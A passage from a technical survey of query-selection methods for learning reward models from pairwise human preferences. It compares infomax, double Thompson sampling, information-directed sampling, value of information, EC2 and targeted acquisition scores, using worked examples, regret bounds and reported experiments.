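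With $K$ options and $T$ queries, they prove that total regret grows no faster than $K^2 \log T$. Going from a thousand queries to a million only doubles $\log T$, so the average regret per query shrinks towards zero. The proof assumes that preferences don't change over time, that display order doesn't matter, and that no two options are exactly tied. The last condition rules out pairs like A and F, which differ by one comma. Near-ties also weaken the guarantee, because the bound grows with the inverse square of the distance between a win probability and 0.5.

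The bound improves to $K \log T + K^2 \log \log T$ when one option beats all the others and each of the others has a single strongest opponent. Both conditions hold under the Bradley-Terry model with no equal rewards, because the best option is every other option's strongest opponent.

None of these bounds applies to the language model version. The original algorithm counts wins for each pair, but a chatbot's responses change with every prompt, so most pairs come up once at most. Li, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits*, say this is why Wu and Liu's method can't be extended to changing prompts. The ban on pairing identical responses also makes logarithmic regret impossible in general. If the best response has a reward of 4 and the runner-up 2, every query incurs a regret of at least 1, however much data the learner has. Melikidze and colleagues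 cite Wu and Liu for a guarantee that regret per query vanishes, but Wu and Liu's proof doesn't cover the rule that Melikidze and colleagues use.

Li and colleagues prove a regret bound for a more closely related algorithm, which draws two reward functions and compares the options that score highest under each. The rewards are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. Up to logarithmic factors, regret over $T$ queries grows as $d\sqrt{T}$, and no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. The bound becomes useful only after many queries because, ignoring constants, $d\sqrt{T}$ is smaller than $T$ only when $T$ exceeds $d^2$, which is a million queries for an embedding of 1,000 numbers.

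Their algorithm also changes the posterior by giving extra weight to reward functions under which some response would have been much better than one of those shown in earlier queries. This makes the learner more likely to try responses that might be excellent. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which introduced the idea for ordinary bandits, gives an example in which standard Thompson sampling is suboptimal because it isn't optimistic enough. The proof by Li and colleagues relies on the extra weight, which the language model version doesn't have.

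### Low regret is not the same as learning

Regret matters when the people who answer are also the users. A chatbot that shows its users two replies and asks which they prefer should avoid showing bad ones. A company that pays people to compare replies has no reason to avoid bad ones if the comparisons are useful. Dwaracherla and colleagues simulate the second situation and judge the finished reward model, so low regret during training isn't their goal. Double Thompson sampling may still suit them, because it selects the responses most likely to be best.

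It has two weaknesses. First, it mostly stops asking about responses that are unlikely to be best. In the example, the learner may never find out whether C is better than D. That matters if the learner later has to predict preferences between poor responses, or if another model trained on its rewards starts to produce them.

The second is that it ignores how much an answer would reveal. Suppose the pool contains E and a copy of E with one comma moved, and when E's reward is +4, each is the favourite half the time. E, its copy, A and B are then equally likely to be the favourite, so one query in six compares E with its copy, which reveals nothing.

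The most useful query for finding the best response may include a response already known not to be the best. For example, a learner might know that response Y has a reward of 2 and response Z has a reward of 0. A third response, X, has a reward of either 3 or −3, with equal probability. Z can't be the best, so double Thompson sampling compares X with Y. If X's reward is 3, the rater will still choose Y 27% of the time, because the gap is only 1. Comparing X with Z leaves a gap of 3 either way, so the rater picks the lower-reward response less than 5% of the time.

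| Query | Expected information gain (bits) | Chance of then choosing the best response | Expected reward lost by that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 0.50 | 86% | 0.15 |
| X against Z | 0.72 | 95% | 0.14 |

X against Z is better on all three measures, though only slightly on the last. Most mistakes after X against Y are choosing Y when X is better by just 1. Showing Z instead of Y also adds 1 to the query's regret, so a learner with live users might reasonably prefer X against Y. Information-directed sampling, discussed in the next section, balances a query's regret against the information it provides.

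Low regret may also help learning. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation*, point out that an answer reveals little when the learner already knows that one response is far better. A small change in the reward gap changes the predicted probability by a quarter as much when the gap is 0, but by less than a hundredth as much when the gap is 5. If both responses are close to the best, the gap between them is small, so the answer can still refine the estimate.

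This argument applies to a learner that already has roughly the right rewards. X is different because its two possible rewards are 6 apart and the learner needs to find out which is right. Comparing X with a response whose reward is halfway between the two settles this most reliably. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm pairs the current favourite with an opponent that has a high estimated reward and an uncertain gap from the favourite, rather than choosing both responses by Thompson sampling.

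## Information about the reward function or about the best response

The main objection to infomax is that it wastes questions on matters that can't affect the final choice, such as the order of C and D in the five-response example. In response, several researchers have kept the information measure but changed what the learner seeks information about.

### The objection

Infomax gives equal weight to every bit of information about the reward function, but many of those bits have no effect on what the learner finally chooses. People can answer only a limited number of questions, so asking about those bits leaves fewer questions for the bits that do affect the choice.

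Infomax by definition values all bits of information about the reward function equally. The dispute is over how many of these bits have no effect on which response the learner chooses, and that depends on which responses will be available.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. A robot collects food for someone but can take only four steps. There is an apple, a cherry, a pear and some corn, and the robot can ask how much the person likes each. Only two routes could be the best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A robot trying to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

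### What an answer is worth

We can measure the waste by calculating how much each answer would improve the learner's final choice. Suppose the learner will pick the response with the highest expected reward. The expected value of information is

$$\text{VOI}(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\max_i \mathbb{E}[r(i) \mid y]\Big] - \max_i \mathbb{E}[r(i)]$$

Before asking any questions, the learner would pick A or B, for an expected reward of 1.5. If it asks the rater to compare A with B, it picks the winner, which has an expected reward of 1.73, an improvement of 0.23. If it asks the rater to compare E with A instead, the rater prefers E 46% of the time. The learner then switches to E, for an expected reward of 3.96. Otherwise it stays with A, for 1.52. The average is 2.64, an improvement of 1.14. Full knowledge of the reward function would raise the expected reward by only 1.5.

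| Query | Information about the reward function (bits) | Information about which response is best (bits) | Expected improvement in the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| C against D | 0.94 | 0 | 0 |
| E against A or B | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| E against C or D | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0 |
| A against B | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| A or B against C or D | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

So the objection holds here. Infomax's first question is worth nothing to a learner that only has to pick one of these five responses. Its second question, E against the winner of C and D, is worth 1.10, so the two questions together are worth slightly less than E against A alone.

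However, the waste may be smaller in practice than in the example, which treats the order of C and D as unrelated to everything else. If D is worse because it cites a source that doesn't exist, the answer could teach a reward model to penalise invented sources in other responses.

The value of information has its own weakness, because it can be zero for a question that would be useful when followed by another. The row for E against C is an example. If the rater prefers E to C, E's expected reward rises from 0 to 1.46, just short of the 1.5 that the learner can already get from A or B. Neither answer changes the choice, so the question's value is zero. But if the rater then also prefers E to D, E's expected reward rises to 3.68, enough to change the choice, because a response with a reward of −4 would probably have lost to C or D.

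Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, use the term "cumulating information" for feedback that improves the choice only in combination with later feedback. They discuss the knowledge gradient algorithm, which values each observation by its immediate effect on the best available choice. It performs well in simulations with Gaussian rewards and short time horizons, but in some simple problems it may pick a suboptimal option every time, however long it runs.

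### Information about which response is best

A learner can avoid this problem by applying the formula for expected information gain to the identity of the best response, $i^*$, instead of the whole reward function:

$$I(i^*; y) = H(i^*) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(i^* \mid y)\big]$$

In the example, E is the best response with probability one half, and A and B with probability one quarter each, so the learner starts with 1.5 bits of uncertainty about $i^*$. Comparing C with D removes none of it. Comparing E with A removes 0.77 bits on average, and comparing E with C removes 0.33, so this score counts information that accumulates over several questions, which the value of information leaves out.

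Russo and Van Roy credit earlier work by Villemonteix and colleagues and by Hennig and Schuler with choosing samples this way to find the maximum of a function that takes a lot of resources to evaluate. This approach is often called entropy search.

An ensemble can estimate the score without any trial updates. Group the members by their favourite response, let $\pi_i$ be the share of members that favour response $i$, and let $\bar{p}_i$ be their average prediction for the pair. Then

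$$I(i^*; y) \approx h(\bar{p}) - \sum_i \pi_i\, h(\bar{p}_i)$$

This needs a large ensemble. With ten members and 100 responses, every member may assign its highest reward to a different response. Each group then has one member, and the formula gives exactly the same score as ordinary expected information gain. The learner would still be using plain infomax, although the formula was meant to target the best response.

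Lindner and colleagues raise two further problems. When the options are policies, meaning complete ways of behaving, there are far too many to track the probability that each is the best. The score also ignores the size of reward differences, so the learner may keep trying to find out which of two policies is better even when they earn almost the same reward. Choice noise limits the second problem in direct comparisons, since comparing two options whose rewards differ by 0.01 yields less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. The problem could still arise with other kinds of feedback, such as precise ratings.

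### Information-directed sampling

Neither entropy search nor infomax minds showing people bad options. Russo and Van Roy's information-directed sampling is for learners that do. It chooses the probabilities $\pi$ of taking each action to minimise

$$\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}$$

where $\Delta(\pi)$ is the expected regret of the next action and $g(\pi)$ is its expected information about which action is best.

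If we treat each pair as an action, E against A has an expected regret of 2.25 and provides 0.77 bits, for a ratio of 6.6. A against B has a lower expected regret, 1.5, but provides so little information that its ratio is 28. E against C has a ratio of 69, and C against D has an infinite ratio. Information-directed sampling therefore compares E with A or B.

The square makes it possible to bound total regret. Suppose the ratio never exceeds some number $\Gamma$. The regret at step $t$ is then at most $\sqrt{\Gamma g_t}$. The total information can't exceed the learner's initial uncertainty $H(i^*)$, and the sum of the square roots is largest when the information is spread evenly over the steps. Over $T$ steps, this gives

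$$\text{total expected regret} \le \sqrt{\Gamma\, T\, H(i^*)}$$

Russo and Van Roy show that the ratio for their method is never larger than the ratio for Thompson sampling, so regret bounds proved for Thompson sampling by bounding this ratio also hold for their method. Their method also had lower regret than Thompson sampling in their simulations of standard bandit problems.

The guarantee doesn't directly apply to chatbots that must always show two different responses. As with double Thompson sampling, the second response keeps adding regret after the learner has nothing left to learn, so the ratio grows without limit.

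Counting regret can change which question a method chooses. In the earlier example with X, Y and Z, Z could not be the best response, but comparing X with Z revealed more about X than comparing X with Y did. Entropy search therefore compares X with Z. Information-directed sampling compares X with Y because Y is a better response to show than Z, which gives this pair a ratio of 4.5, compared with 8.7 for X and Z.

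The name can mislead. Asghari and colleagues call their method "information-directed exploration", but it uses the variance rule and not this ratio.

### A version for human feedback

Qi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Information-Directed Sampling*, adapt the idea to comparisons of trajectories. Their learner maximises a sum instead of minimising a ratio:

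$$\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the policy}] + \frac{\lambda}{2} \times \text{information about the learning target}$$

The learner runs the policy that maximises this sum, and the rater compares the resulting trajectory with one from a fixed baseline policy.

The learner's choice of question depends strongly on the weight $\lambda/2$. Suppose we score pairs in the five-response example by their average reward plus a weight times their information about the whole reward function. With a weight of 1 per bit, the learner compares A with B. With a weight of 2, it compares E with A, and with a weight of 30, it goes back to comparing C with D. The regret bound of Qi and colleagues uses a weight that grows with the square root of the planned number of rounds, so a learner planning for many rounds could still choose the same question as under infomax.

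To narrow the target, the paper groups the possible environments and seeks information only about a simplified environment based on those groups. The best policy for one environment in a group must earn nearly the same reward in any other environment in that group. By that definition, two reward functions that differ only in the order of C and D could share a group. But the paper's method for constructing groups requires all the rewards to be close, so it would separate these two.

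For single choices with rewards linear in $d$ features, the regret bound grows as $\sqrt{dT}$, compared with $d\sqrt{T}$ for the Thompson sampling algorithm of Li, Zhao and Gu. This comparison leaves out a factor for the complexity of the possible reward functions. The bound assumes that the posterior eventually converges to the true environment, and the regret includes only the learner's trajectory, not the baseline's.

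The learner sees only which trajectory the rater prefers, but the information term treats the trajectories' rewards as if the learner could see them too. The term therefore makes little allowance for noise in the rater's choices, and can give a high score to a pair that the rater can't tell apart.

### Information about differences in value

Lindner and colleagues' own method, Information Directed Reward Learning, targets the difference in value between policies that might be the best. It works as follows:

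1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find a good policy for each, as in Thompson sampling. These are the candidate policies.
2. Find the two candidates whose difference in expected return is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer is expected to reveal most about that difference.
4. Update the reward model, and sometimes the candidates too.

When the reward model is a Gaussian process and the questions are suitable, step 2 picks the pair whose difference in reward has the largest variance, and step 3 picks the question that would leave the smallest variance.

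Unlike in double Thompson sampling, the question in step 3 doesn't have to compare the two candidates. In the example with X, Y and Z, the candidates are X and Y, but the learner asks about X and Z.

The strongest results come from two simulated tasks in which a robot moves along a corridor and stops at a goal. Here a simulated expert rated short clips instead of comparing them. The table shows the final policy's regret after 20 questions.

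| How the learner chose questions | Swimmer robot | Ant robot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the reward function | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information about differences in value | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with candidates updated only once | 7.6 | 12 |

Plain infomax did no better than random choice. It spread its questions over the whole corridor, including parts that were irrelevant to improving the current policy. The targeted method's questions began near the robot's starting point and moved along the corridor as the policy improved. This method found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall. It also took about 40 hours to run, compared with two or three for the other methods.

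With comparisons, the advantage was smaller. In a driving simulator, the targeted method did only slightly better than infomax. On eight standard robot control tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons each, the targeted method learned faster on average but did worse than random choice on a few tasks. It could also choose from clips of its candidate policies, which the other methods didn't have. Removing these clips lowered its performance on average but improved it on at least one task, so some of the differences probably came from which clips were available rather than from the scoring rule.

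### Comparing the right two responses

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, also target differences in reward, but they use optimism instead of an information measure. An optimistic learner favours responses that could plausibly be very good. Li and Yan show that such a learner can identify the uncertainty that matters and still choose a comparison that doesn't reduce it.

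In their example, one response has a reward of 1 and two others have rewards of 0. If the learner has never shown the good response, it is very unsure how the other two compare with it, and its optimism leads it to favour those two. Because it draws both responses in each query from its current policy, it keeps comparing the two poor responses with each other and learns nothing about the good one.

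Li and Yan prove that, with probability at least 16%, one existing algorithm gets stuck like this for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the largest possible reward divided by $\beta$. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original language model, and is usually small.

One remedy, from Li and Yan, is to compare a response from the latest policy with one from the previous policy, which improves as training goes on. Comparing each new response with one from the original model fails if that model mostly produces poor responses, because the new response nearly always wins and the learner can't tell which of its good responses is best. Li and Yan prove that the regret of their method grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or $\sqrt{T}$ when there is no penalty. The proof assumes a fixed set of responses and no prompts, so it doesn't cover a working chatbot.

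### Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour

What counts as useful information depends on the task, so Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer define it. The designer supplies a function $f(r, r')$ that measures how similarly two reward functions behave. The learner then asks the question that should make the remaining plausible reward functions most alike:

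$$\text{score}(a,b) = \mathbb{E}_y\Big[\mathbb{E}_{r, r' \mid y}\big[f(r, r')\big]\Big]$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are two independent draws from the posterior after the answer $y$. The learner can calculate this by reweighting samples from its current posterior, so it doesn't need to draw new samples for every possible answer.

Suppose $f$ is 1 if two reward functions have the same best response and 0 otherwise. In the five-response example, two random draws agree 38% of the time before any questions. Comparing E with A raises this to 69%, comparing A with B raises it to 40%, and comparing C with D leaves it unchanged. Now suppose $f$ is 1 only if both reward functions rank all five responses in the same order. Agreement starts at 12.5%. Comparing E with A raises it to 23%, and comparing C with D, infomax's choice, raises it to 25%, so infomax's choice is again the best.

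Ellis and colleagues also show that infomax is a special case of their score if $f$ can depend on the answers so far. They discuss another criterion, maximum regret, which selects two plausible reward functions where mistaking one for the other would lose a lot of reward, and shows the rater the best option under each. In the five-response example, this also selects a comparison of E with A or B. The method requires finding the best option for any given reward function, which can be slow when the options are robot trajectories.

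They tested their method by learning a reward function in one setting and using it in another. In one test, the learner asked about a feeding robot with one type of arm, then used what it learned on a different arm. In another, it asked about comments from a Reddit forum for veterinary questions and was tested on comments from a philosophy forum. Each comment had 11 features, such as readability and sentiment, which simulated raters weighted at random. The targeted scores outperformed infomax by up to 85% across these tests and one with synthetic data.

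Part of this advantage came from the targeted learners having examples from the setting where the reward function would be used, which infomax had no way to use. Choosing $f$ was also less straightforward than it sounds. On the Reddit task, one version of the score eventually did better than a second version on the measure that the second was designed to improve.

### Choosing between treatments

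*Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (Giordani, Even and colleagues, 2026) provides a fairer test because it gives two targeted rules the same information about the final use. Its example is Parkinson's disease, where a drug may reduce tremor but worsen cognition. A clinician compares pairs of outcomes, and the learner uses the answers to estimate the probability that, among similar patients, one drug's outcome would be preferable to another's. This probability is the treatment effect, and it determines which drug to recommend.

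Their score is the expected information a question gives about the treatment effect. A question with a very uncertain answer can still score zero if that answer is unrelated to the choice of drug. They compared this score with infomax and with expected predictive information gain, which measures information about the answers to a chosen set of future comparisons. For both their score and expected predictive information gain, they used the same pairs of outcomes, one from each drug. Expected predictive information gain measured information about the preference within each pair, while their score measured information about the average over the pairs.

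The table shows the mean squared error in the treatment effect after 80 comparisons, multiplied by 1,000.

| Difference between the drugs | Random | Infomax | Information about each pair | Information about the treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Mild | 10.6 | 8.7 | 5.3 | 2.4 |
| Strong | 24.3 | 18.3 | 6.6 | 1.3 |

When the drugs had nearly the same effects, targeting made no clear difference, because the treatment effect is then close to 0.5 whatever the clinician prefers. With larger differences, targeting helped a lot. In the mild case, the regret from recommending the wrong drug was about a quarter of infomax's after 80 comparisons. The advantage shrank with more questions. After 150 comparisons, the errors in the mild case were 1.7 for infomax, 0.4 for information about each pair and 0.3 for information about the treatment effect.

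The clinician was simulated and followed one consistent set of preferences, apart from random noise. Giordani and colleagues also warn that the learned preferences may be less accurate for groups that are rare among the target patients, since the learner gains less from asking about them.

### When the options will change

All of these methods require at least a rough idea of what the reward function will be used for. Suppose a safety filter later blocks A, B and E, leaving only C and D. The learner's expected reward is then −3.5 if it guesses and −1.03 if it has asked about C and D. Asking about C and D, which was worthless before, now adds 2.47 to the expected reward, more than asking about E and A added originally. If the learner assigns at least a 32% probability to this filter being applied, C against D is the better first question.

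Untargeted infomax is therefore the natural choice when the reward function must apply to new options or tasks that nobody can yet describe. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not produce the reward model that generalises best, because it learns what it needs for one environment. They suggest targeting a range of environments instead, which is a sensible compromise when the designer can specify the range.

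But aiming to learn the whole reward function doesn't guarantee that infomax will learn it well. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated people choosing settings for an assistive device such as an exoskeleton. The learner had to discover how each setting affects the person (their energy use, for example) and which effects the person prefers. Each question compared a new setting with the previous one.

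Boundary lookahead simulates the possible results of trying a setting and updates both models for each result. It then calculates how much uncertainty would remain over a group of other settings whose comparison with the current one is still in doubt. This targets preferences that are hard to predict rather than the best setting.

Random choice needed 958 queries to reduce the error in predicted preferences to 10%, while infomax needed 563 and boundary lookahead needed 413. At two minutes a query, boundary lookahead would save 18 hours of a person's time compared with random choice. These figures depend heavily on how hard the test is. When the differences in reward were clearer, boundary lookahead reached the same error after about 50 queries.

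Infomax lost its advantage as the number of effects that people might care about increased, and with the largest number tested it needed more queries than random choice. Park and Collins suggest that infomax tended to choose queries from parts of the space where there was little data and the plausible reward functions disagreed only because they extrapolated differently. Infomax was also at a disadvantage in this test because it scored each setting by its predicted effects and ignored the uncertainty in that prediction, which boundary lookahead took into account.

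After 1,000 queries, the learner used its models to choose the best setting. With all settings available, infomax and boundary lookahead did about equally well. Park and Collins then restricted four of the eight controls in 210 ways, as a new device or safety rule might, and had the learner choose again without asking more questions. Boundary lookahead did best across these restrictions. Park and Collins have not yet tested the method with people.

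## Choosing one question at a time and choosing in batches

Almost all the rules so far are greedy, meaning they score a query by its own answer and ignore the queries that will follow. A learner could instead plan ahead, but a full plan must name a query for every possible series of answers. A plan for five queries covers 31 situations (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16), so with ten pairs to choose from there are $10^{31}$ plans. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010) explain in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* that finding the plan that needs the fewest queries on average is NP-hard, and that even approximating it well is hard.

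How much a greedy learner loses depends mostly on whether questions have diminishing returns.

### Diminishing returns

The value of a set of questions has diminishing returns, or is submodular, if adding a question to a short list helps at least as much as adding it to a longer list that contains the short one. Golovin and Krause (2010) credit Nemhauser and colleagues with showing that greedy selection is close to optimal in this case.

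Expected information has this property if the noise in different answers is independent, as in the Bradley-Terry model. *BALAR* (2026), which describes a system that chooses questions for users by mutual information, proves that under this assumption greedy selection provides at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the information from the best fixed set of the same size. If the best ten questions would provide 5 bits, ten chosen greedily would provide at least about 3.2. A plan that adapts to the answers could do better than any set fixed in advance, and the theorem doesn't limit by how much.

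Comparing greedy selection with adaptive plans usually requires a stronger property, adaptive submodularity, which means that the expected benefit of a question never rises as answers come in, whatever those answers are. Infomax with comparisons doesn't have this property. In the five-response example, comparing E with C is worth 0.63 bits at the start. If the rater first prefers C to D, the value of comparing E with C rises to 0.83 bits, and if the rater prefers D to C, it falls to 0.07. The average is 0.45 bits, so returns diminish on average but not after every answer.

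*Beyond Adaptive Submodularity* (Fujii and Sakaue, 2019) extends the guarantees for greedy selection to a wider class of problems. Its examples are spreading influence through a network and choosing features for a prediction, so it is unclear how much the result would help with preference queries.

### How many questions infomax needs

We can also judge a rule by how many questions it needs to identify the right hypothesis. If the answers are noiseless, infomax needs on average at most $\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as many questions as the best plan, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, this bound is about eight.

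Greedy selection can do much worse when the probabilities are uneven. *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization* (Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues, 2024) cites problems constructed by Loveland in which greedy selection needs at least $n/16$ times as many questions as the best plan for $n$ hypotheses, which is more than 60 times as many for 1,000 hypotheses.

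They argue that infomax usually does well because a fairly even question is usually available. Suppose that at every step the learner can find a yes/no question whose predicted probability of "yes" is within $\omega$ of 0.5. If the answers contain no noise, the average number of questions is at most

$$\frac{H}{h(0.5 + \omega)}$$

where $H$ is the initial uncertainty in bits and $h$ is the entropy of a two-way answer. No method can need fewer than $H$ questions on average. In a dataset of bird species, $\omega$ was 0.22, so infomax needs at most 17% more than this minimum. Even with $\omega = 0.4$, it needs only about twice the minimum.

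If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the answers are wrong, the denominator becomes $h(0.5+\omega) - h(\varepsilon)$. With 10% errors, the bound is 2.4 times $H$ for $\omega = 0.2$. It is infinite for $\omega = 0.4$, because the errors alone may account for the uncertainty in an answer with a predicted probability of 0.9.

This version assumes the same error rate for every question, so it doesn't apply to raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model.

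Greedy selection can be exactly optimal when the error rate is constant and the learner can ask any question. *Twenty Questions with Noise* discusses one example, probabilistic bisection, which searches for a number by asking whether it lies above the median of the learner's current beliefs. Bisection is optimal when both answers have the same error rate.

*Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning* (Pallone, Frazier and Henderson, 2017) extends this kind of result to choices between options with several features. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. The learner can invent any options, so it can always build a pair that splits its beliefs evenly. If 10% of answers are wrong, that question provides 0.53 bits, the most any question can provide. An equally good question will always be available next time, so planning ahead gains nothing.

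An algorithm that learns preferences between chatbot responses has neither advantage, because it must choose from the responses in the pool and its raters make more mistakes when the responses are close. Under the noise model of Pallone and colleagues, by contrast, people could tell 4.9 metres per second from 5.1 as reliably as 2.5 from 7.5.

### A case where greedy selection fails

Golovin and colleagues construct a problem in which questions are worthless alone but valuable together. Here is a version of it about preferences.

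A rater has a favourite among 16 versions of a reply. Each version is long or short, formal or casual, with or without examples, and with or without headings. The rater answers questions about these features by clicking one of two buttons, but there is a 50% chance that the buttons are wired the wrong way round, which would reverse every answer. The learner can test the buttons. It can also ask in writing whether a particular version is the favourite, and that answer is always reliable.

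| Question | Information about the favourite (bits) | Information about the favourite and the wiring (bits) | Conflicting pairs separated, out of 480 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the buttons reversed? | 0 | 1 | 360 |
| Long or short? | 0 | 1 | 360 |
| Is version 7 your favourite? | 0.34 | 0.34 | 86 |

A learner that chooses questions only for information about the favourite never tests the buttons, because knowing the wiring alone doesn't help it tell which version the rater likes. It never asks about length either, because a click on "long" is equally likely to mean "long" or "short" when the buttons are untested. Instead, it asks about the versions one by one, which takes about 8.5 questions on average. Testing the buttons and asking about the four features takes five. With 1,024 versions, asking one by one takes about 500 questions, while testing the buttons and asking about the features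 takes about 11.

Choosing by the value of information fails in the same way. Golovin and colleagues prove that any greedy rule also fails this way if it depends only on how an answer changes the probabilities of the possible favourites.

Infomax over everything the learner doesn't know, including the wiring, solves this problem in five questions. The targeted scores from the last section target only the best response, so they can undervalue questions that make later answers useful.

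But untargeted infomax can also do badly. Suppose there are 100 versions, each question asks about one of them, and the learner only needs to know whether version 100 is the favourite. Every question provides the same amount of information about which version is the favourite, so untargeted infomax does not prioritise version 100 and needs about 50 questions on average, while a learner that seeks information about the actual decision asks about version 100 first and needs only one question.

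### Cutting edges between hypotheses

EC2, short for equivalence class edge cutting, handles both cases. Golovin and colleagues define it as follows:

1. List every hypothesis. In the button example there are 32, one for each combination of favourite and wiring.
2. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses that call for different decisions. Here that means different favourites, which gives 480 edges.
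3. Weight each edge by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities.
4. Ask the question expected to cut the most weight. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses.

The table's last column shows the expected number of edges each question cuts. Testing the buttons rules out 16 hypotheses and leaves 120 edges, although every version is still equally likely to be the favourite. Later questions reduce the number of edges to 28, 6, 1 and 0, so EC2 finishes in five questions.

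The weight of the edges cut is adaptively submodular, so EC2 asks on average at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as many questions as the best plan. For the 32 hypotheses this factor is about eight, which is a loose guarantee given that EC2 finds a five-question solution.

EC2 needs answers that rule hypotheses out. Under the Bradley-Terry model, every answer is possible under every reward function, so a single answer rules none of them out. Golovin and colleagues get round this by treating the noise as another unknown. This works when the noise can take only a few forms, but if each answer can be wrong independently, the number of forms doubles with every question. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) adds that noise may leave some edges between hypotheses uncut even after the learner has asked every question.

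For such cases, Golovin and colleagues propose a faster approximation, EffECXtive. It picks the question that most increases the chance that two independent draws from the posterior agree. This score is the same as that of Ellis and colleagues when their similarity function counts only exact matches. But the approximation lacks EC2's protection. In the button example, it gives the button test a score of zero and selects questions about the versions one by one.

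In their experiment, simulated people chose between two lotteries at a time, with payoffs of −$10, $0 or $10, following the Bradley-Terry model. The learner had to find out which of four economic theories best described a person's choices. EffECXtive identified the right theory more often than infomax, and infomax did better than choosing questions at random. Predictive entropy and the value of information did worse than random. In the more realistic case where the theories' parameters were also uncertain, infomax did marginally better than EffECXtive.

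*Sequential Information Maximization* (2015) analyzes when infomax is nearly optimal under persistent noise, which a learner can't average away by repeating a question. The paper proves that greedy selection gets close to the maximum information if the noise satisfies a separability condition, which roughly means that different true answers must still look different after the noise is applied. It also gives examples in which separability is too low and greedy selection fails to pick informative questions. Near-ties would probably be a problem, because a rater's answers look almost the same whichever response is slightly better.

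### Bounds for comparisons

Some guarantees are specific to preference queries. *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits* (Saha, 2021) analyses a rule that picks the maximally informative pair. The learner first discards every response that, with high confidence, is not the best. From the rest, it picks the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. In the five-response example, C and D drop out and the learner compares E with A or B. If rewards are a weighted sum of known features, the regret grows at the same rate as Li, Zhao and Gu's bound for Thompson sampling.

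*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* bounds the number of answers the learner needs, rather than the regret. The learner must predict the preferred response in every pair on a fixed list, allowing a small probability $\delta$ of any mistake. The analysis assumes that rewards are linear in the embedding, that no pair is exactly tied, and that the learner knows a lower bound on how sharply preference probabilities respond to reward gaps.

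The main term in the bound is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\,\max_{d}\;\frac{d^\top H_\lambda^{-1} d}{(\theta^\top d)^2}$$

As before, $d$ is the difference between a pair's embeddings and $\theta$ is the vector of true weights. $\lambda$ is the share of queries that goes to each pair, and $H_\lambda$ is the Fisher information from an average query. The numerator measures the remaining uncertainty about the pair's reward gap, and the denominator is the gap squared. All else equal, a pair with a gap of 0.1 needs 100 times as many answers as a pair with a gap of 1.

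The paper also proves that no method with the same reliability can do much better than this term, though how close the two bounds are depends on the largest reward gap. If that gap is 5, the bounds can differ by a factor of about 19, not counting other constants and logarithms.

The other terms make the bound useless for a typical language model. The algorithm begins with a warm-up phase whose length grows with the square of the embedding's size. Liu and colleagues give an embedding size of 4,096 for a Llama model with seven billion parameters. By the paper's formula, the warm-up alone would take more than 20 billion queries. The algorithm must also repeat all the queries from its main phase at the end, because its confidence bound holds only for queries chosen without using the answers.

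The paper's simpler greedy rule may be more useful. It scores each pair by the half-width of the confidence interval around its reward gap, minus the size of the estimated gap. A pair with a gap of 3 ± 2 scores −1, which is low because the learner already knows which response is better. A pair with a gap of 0.2 ± 1 scores 0.8. A rule based only on interval width would pick the first pair.

One constructed case has 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the width rule needs about 10,000 answers and the greedy rule about 200, because the width rule spreads questions equally over all the pairs until the hardest one is settled. The paper proves this advantage only for this type of case.

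### Training a language model to plan

A learner can also look several questions ahead. In the button example, looking two steps ahead is enough to find the more informative plan. Testing the buttons and then asking about length provides 1 bit about the favourite, while asking about two particular versions provides 0.67 bits.

Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026), in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, train a language model to plan in this way, so that it doesn't have to search through possible questions during a conversation. The training task is the game Twenty Questions:

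1. The model reads the conversation so far, reasons in writing, and asks a question.
2. A separate, larger language model estimates the probability of each answer for every item in a fixed list of possibilities.
3. The training program calculates the question's expected information gain from these probabilities.
4. The conversation continues for several more questions, and reinforcement learning rewards the first question for the information gained along the way.

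The reward for a question at step $t$ is

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \gamma^k\, \text{EIG}_{t+k}$$

where $K$ is the number of questions counted and $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later ones. With $K = 1$, the model learns greedy infomax. With a larger $K$, it can get credit for testing the buttons, but only if it goes on to ask about a feature. A model that never asks good follow-up questions will never find out that the first question was useful.

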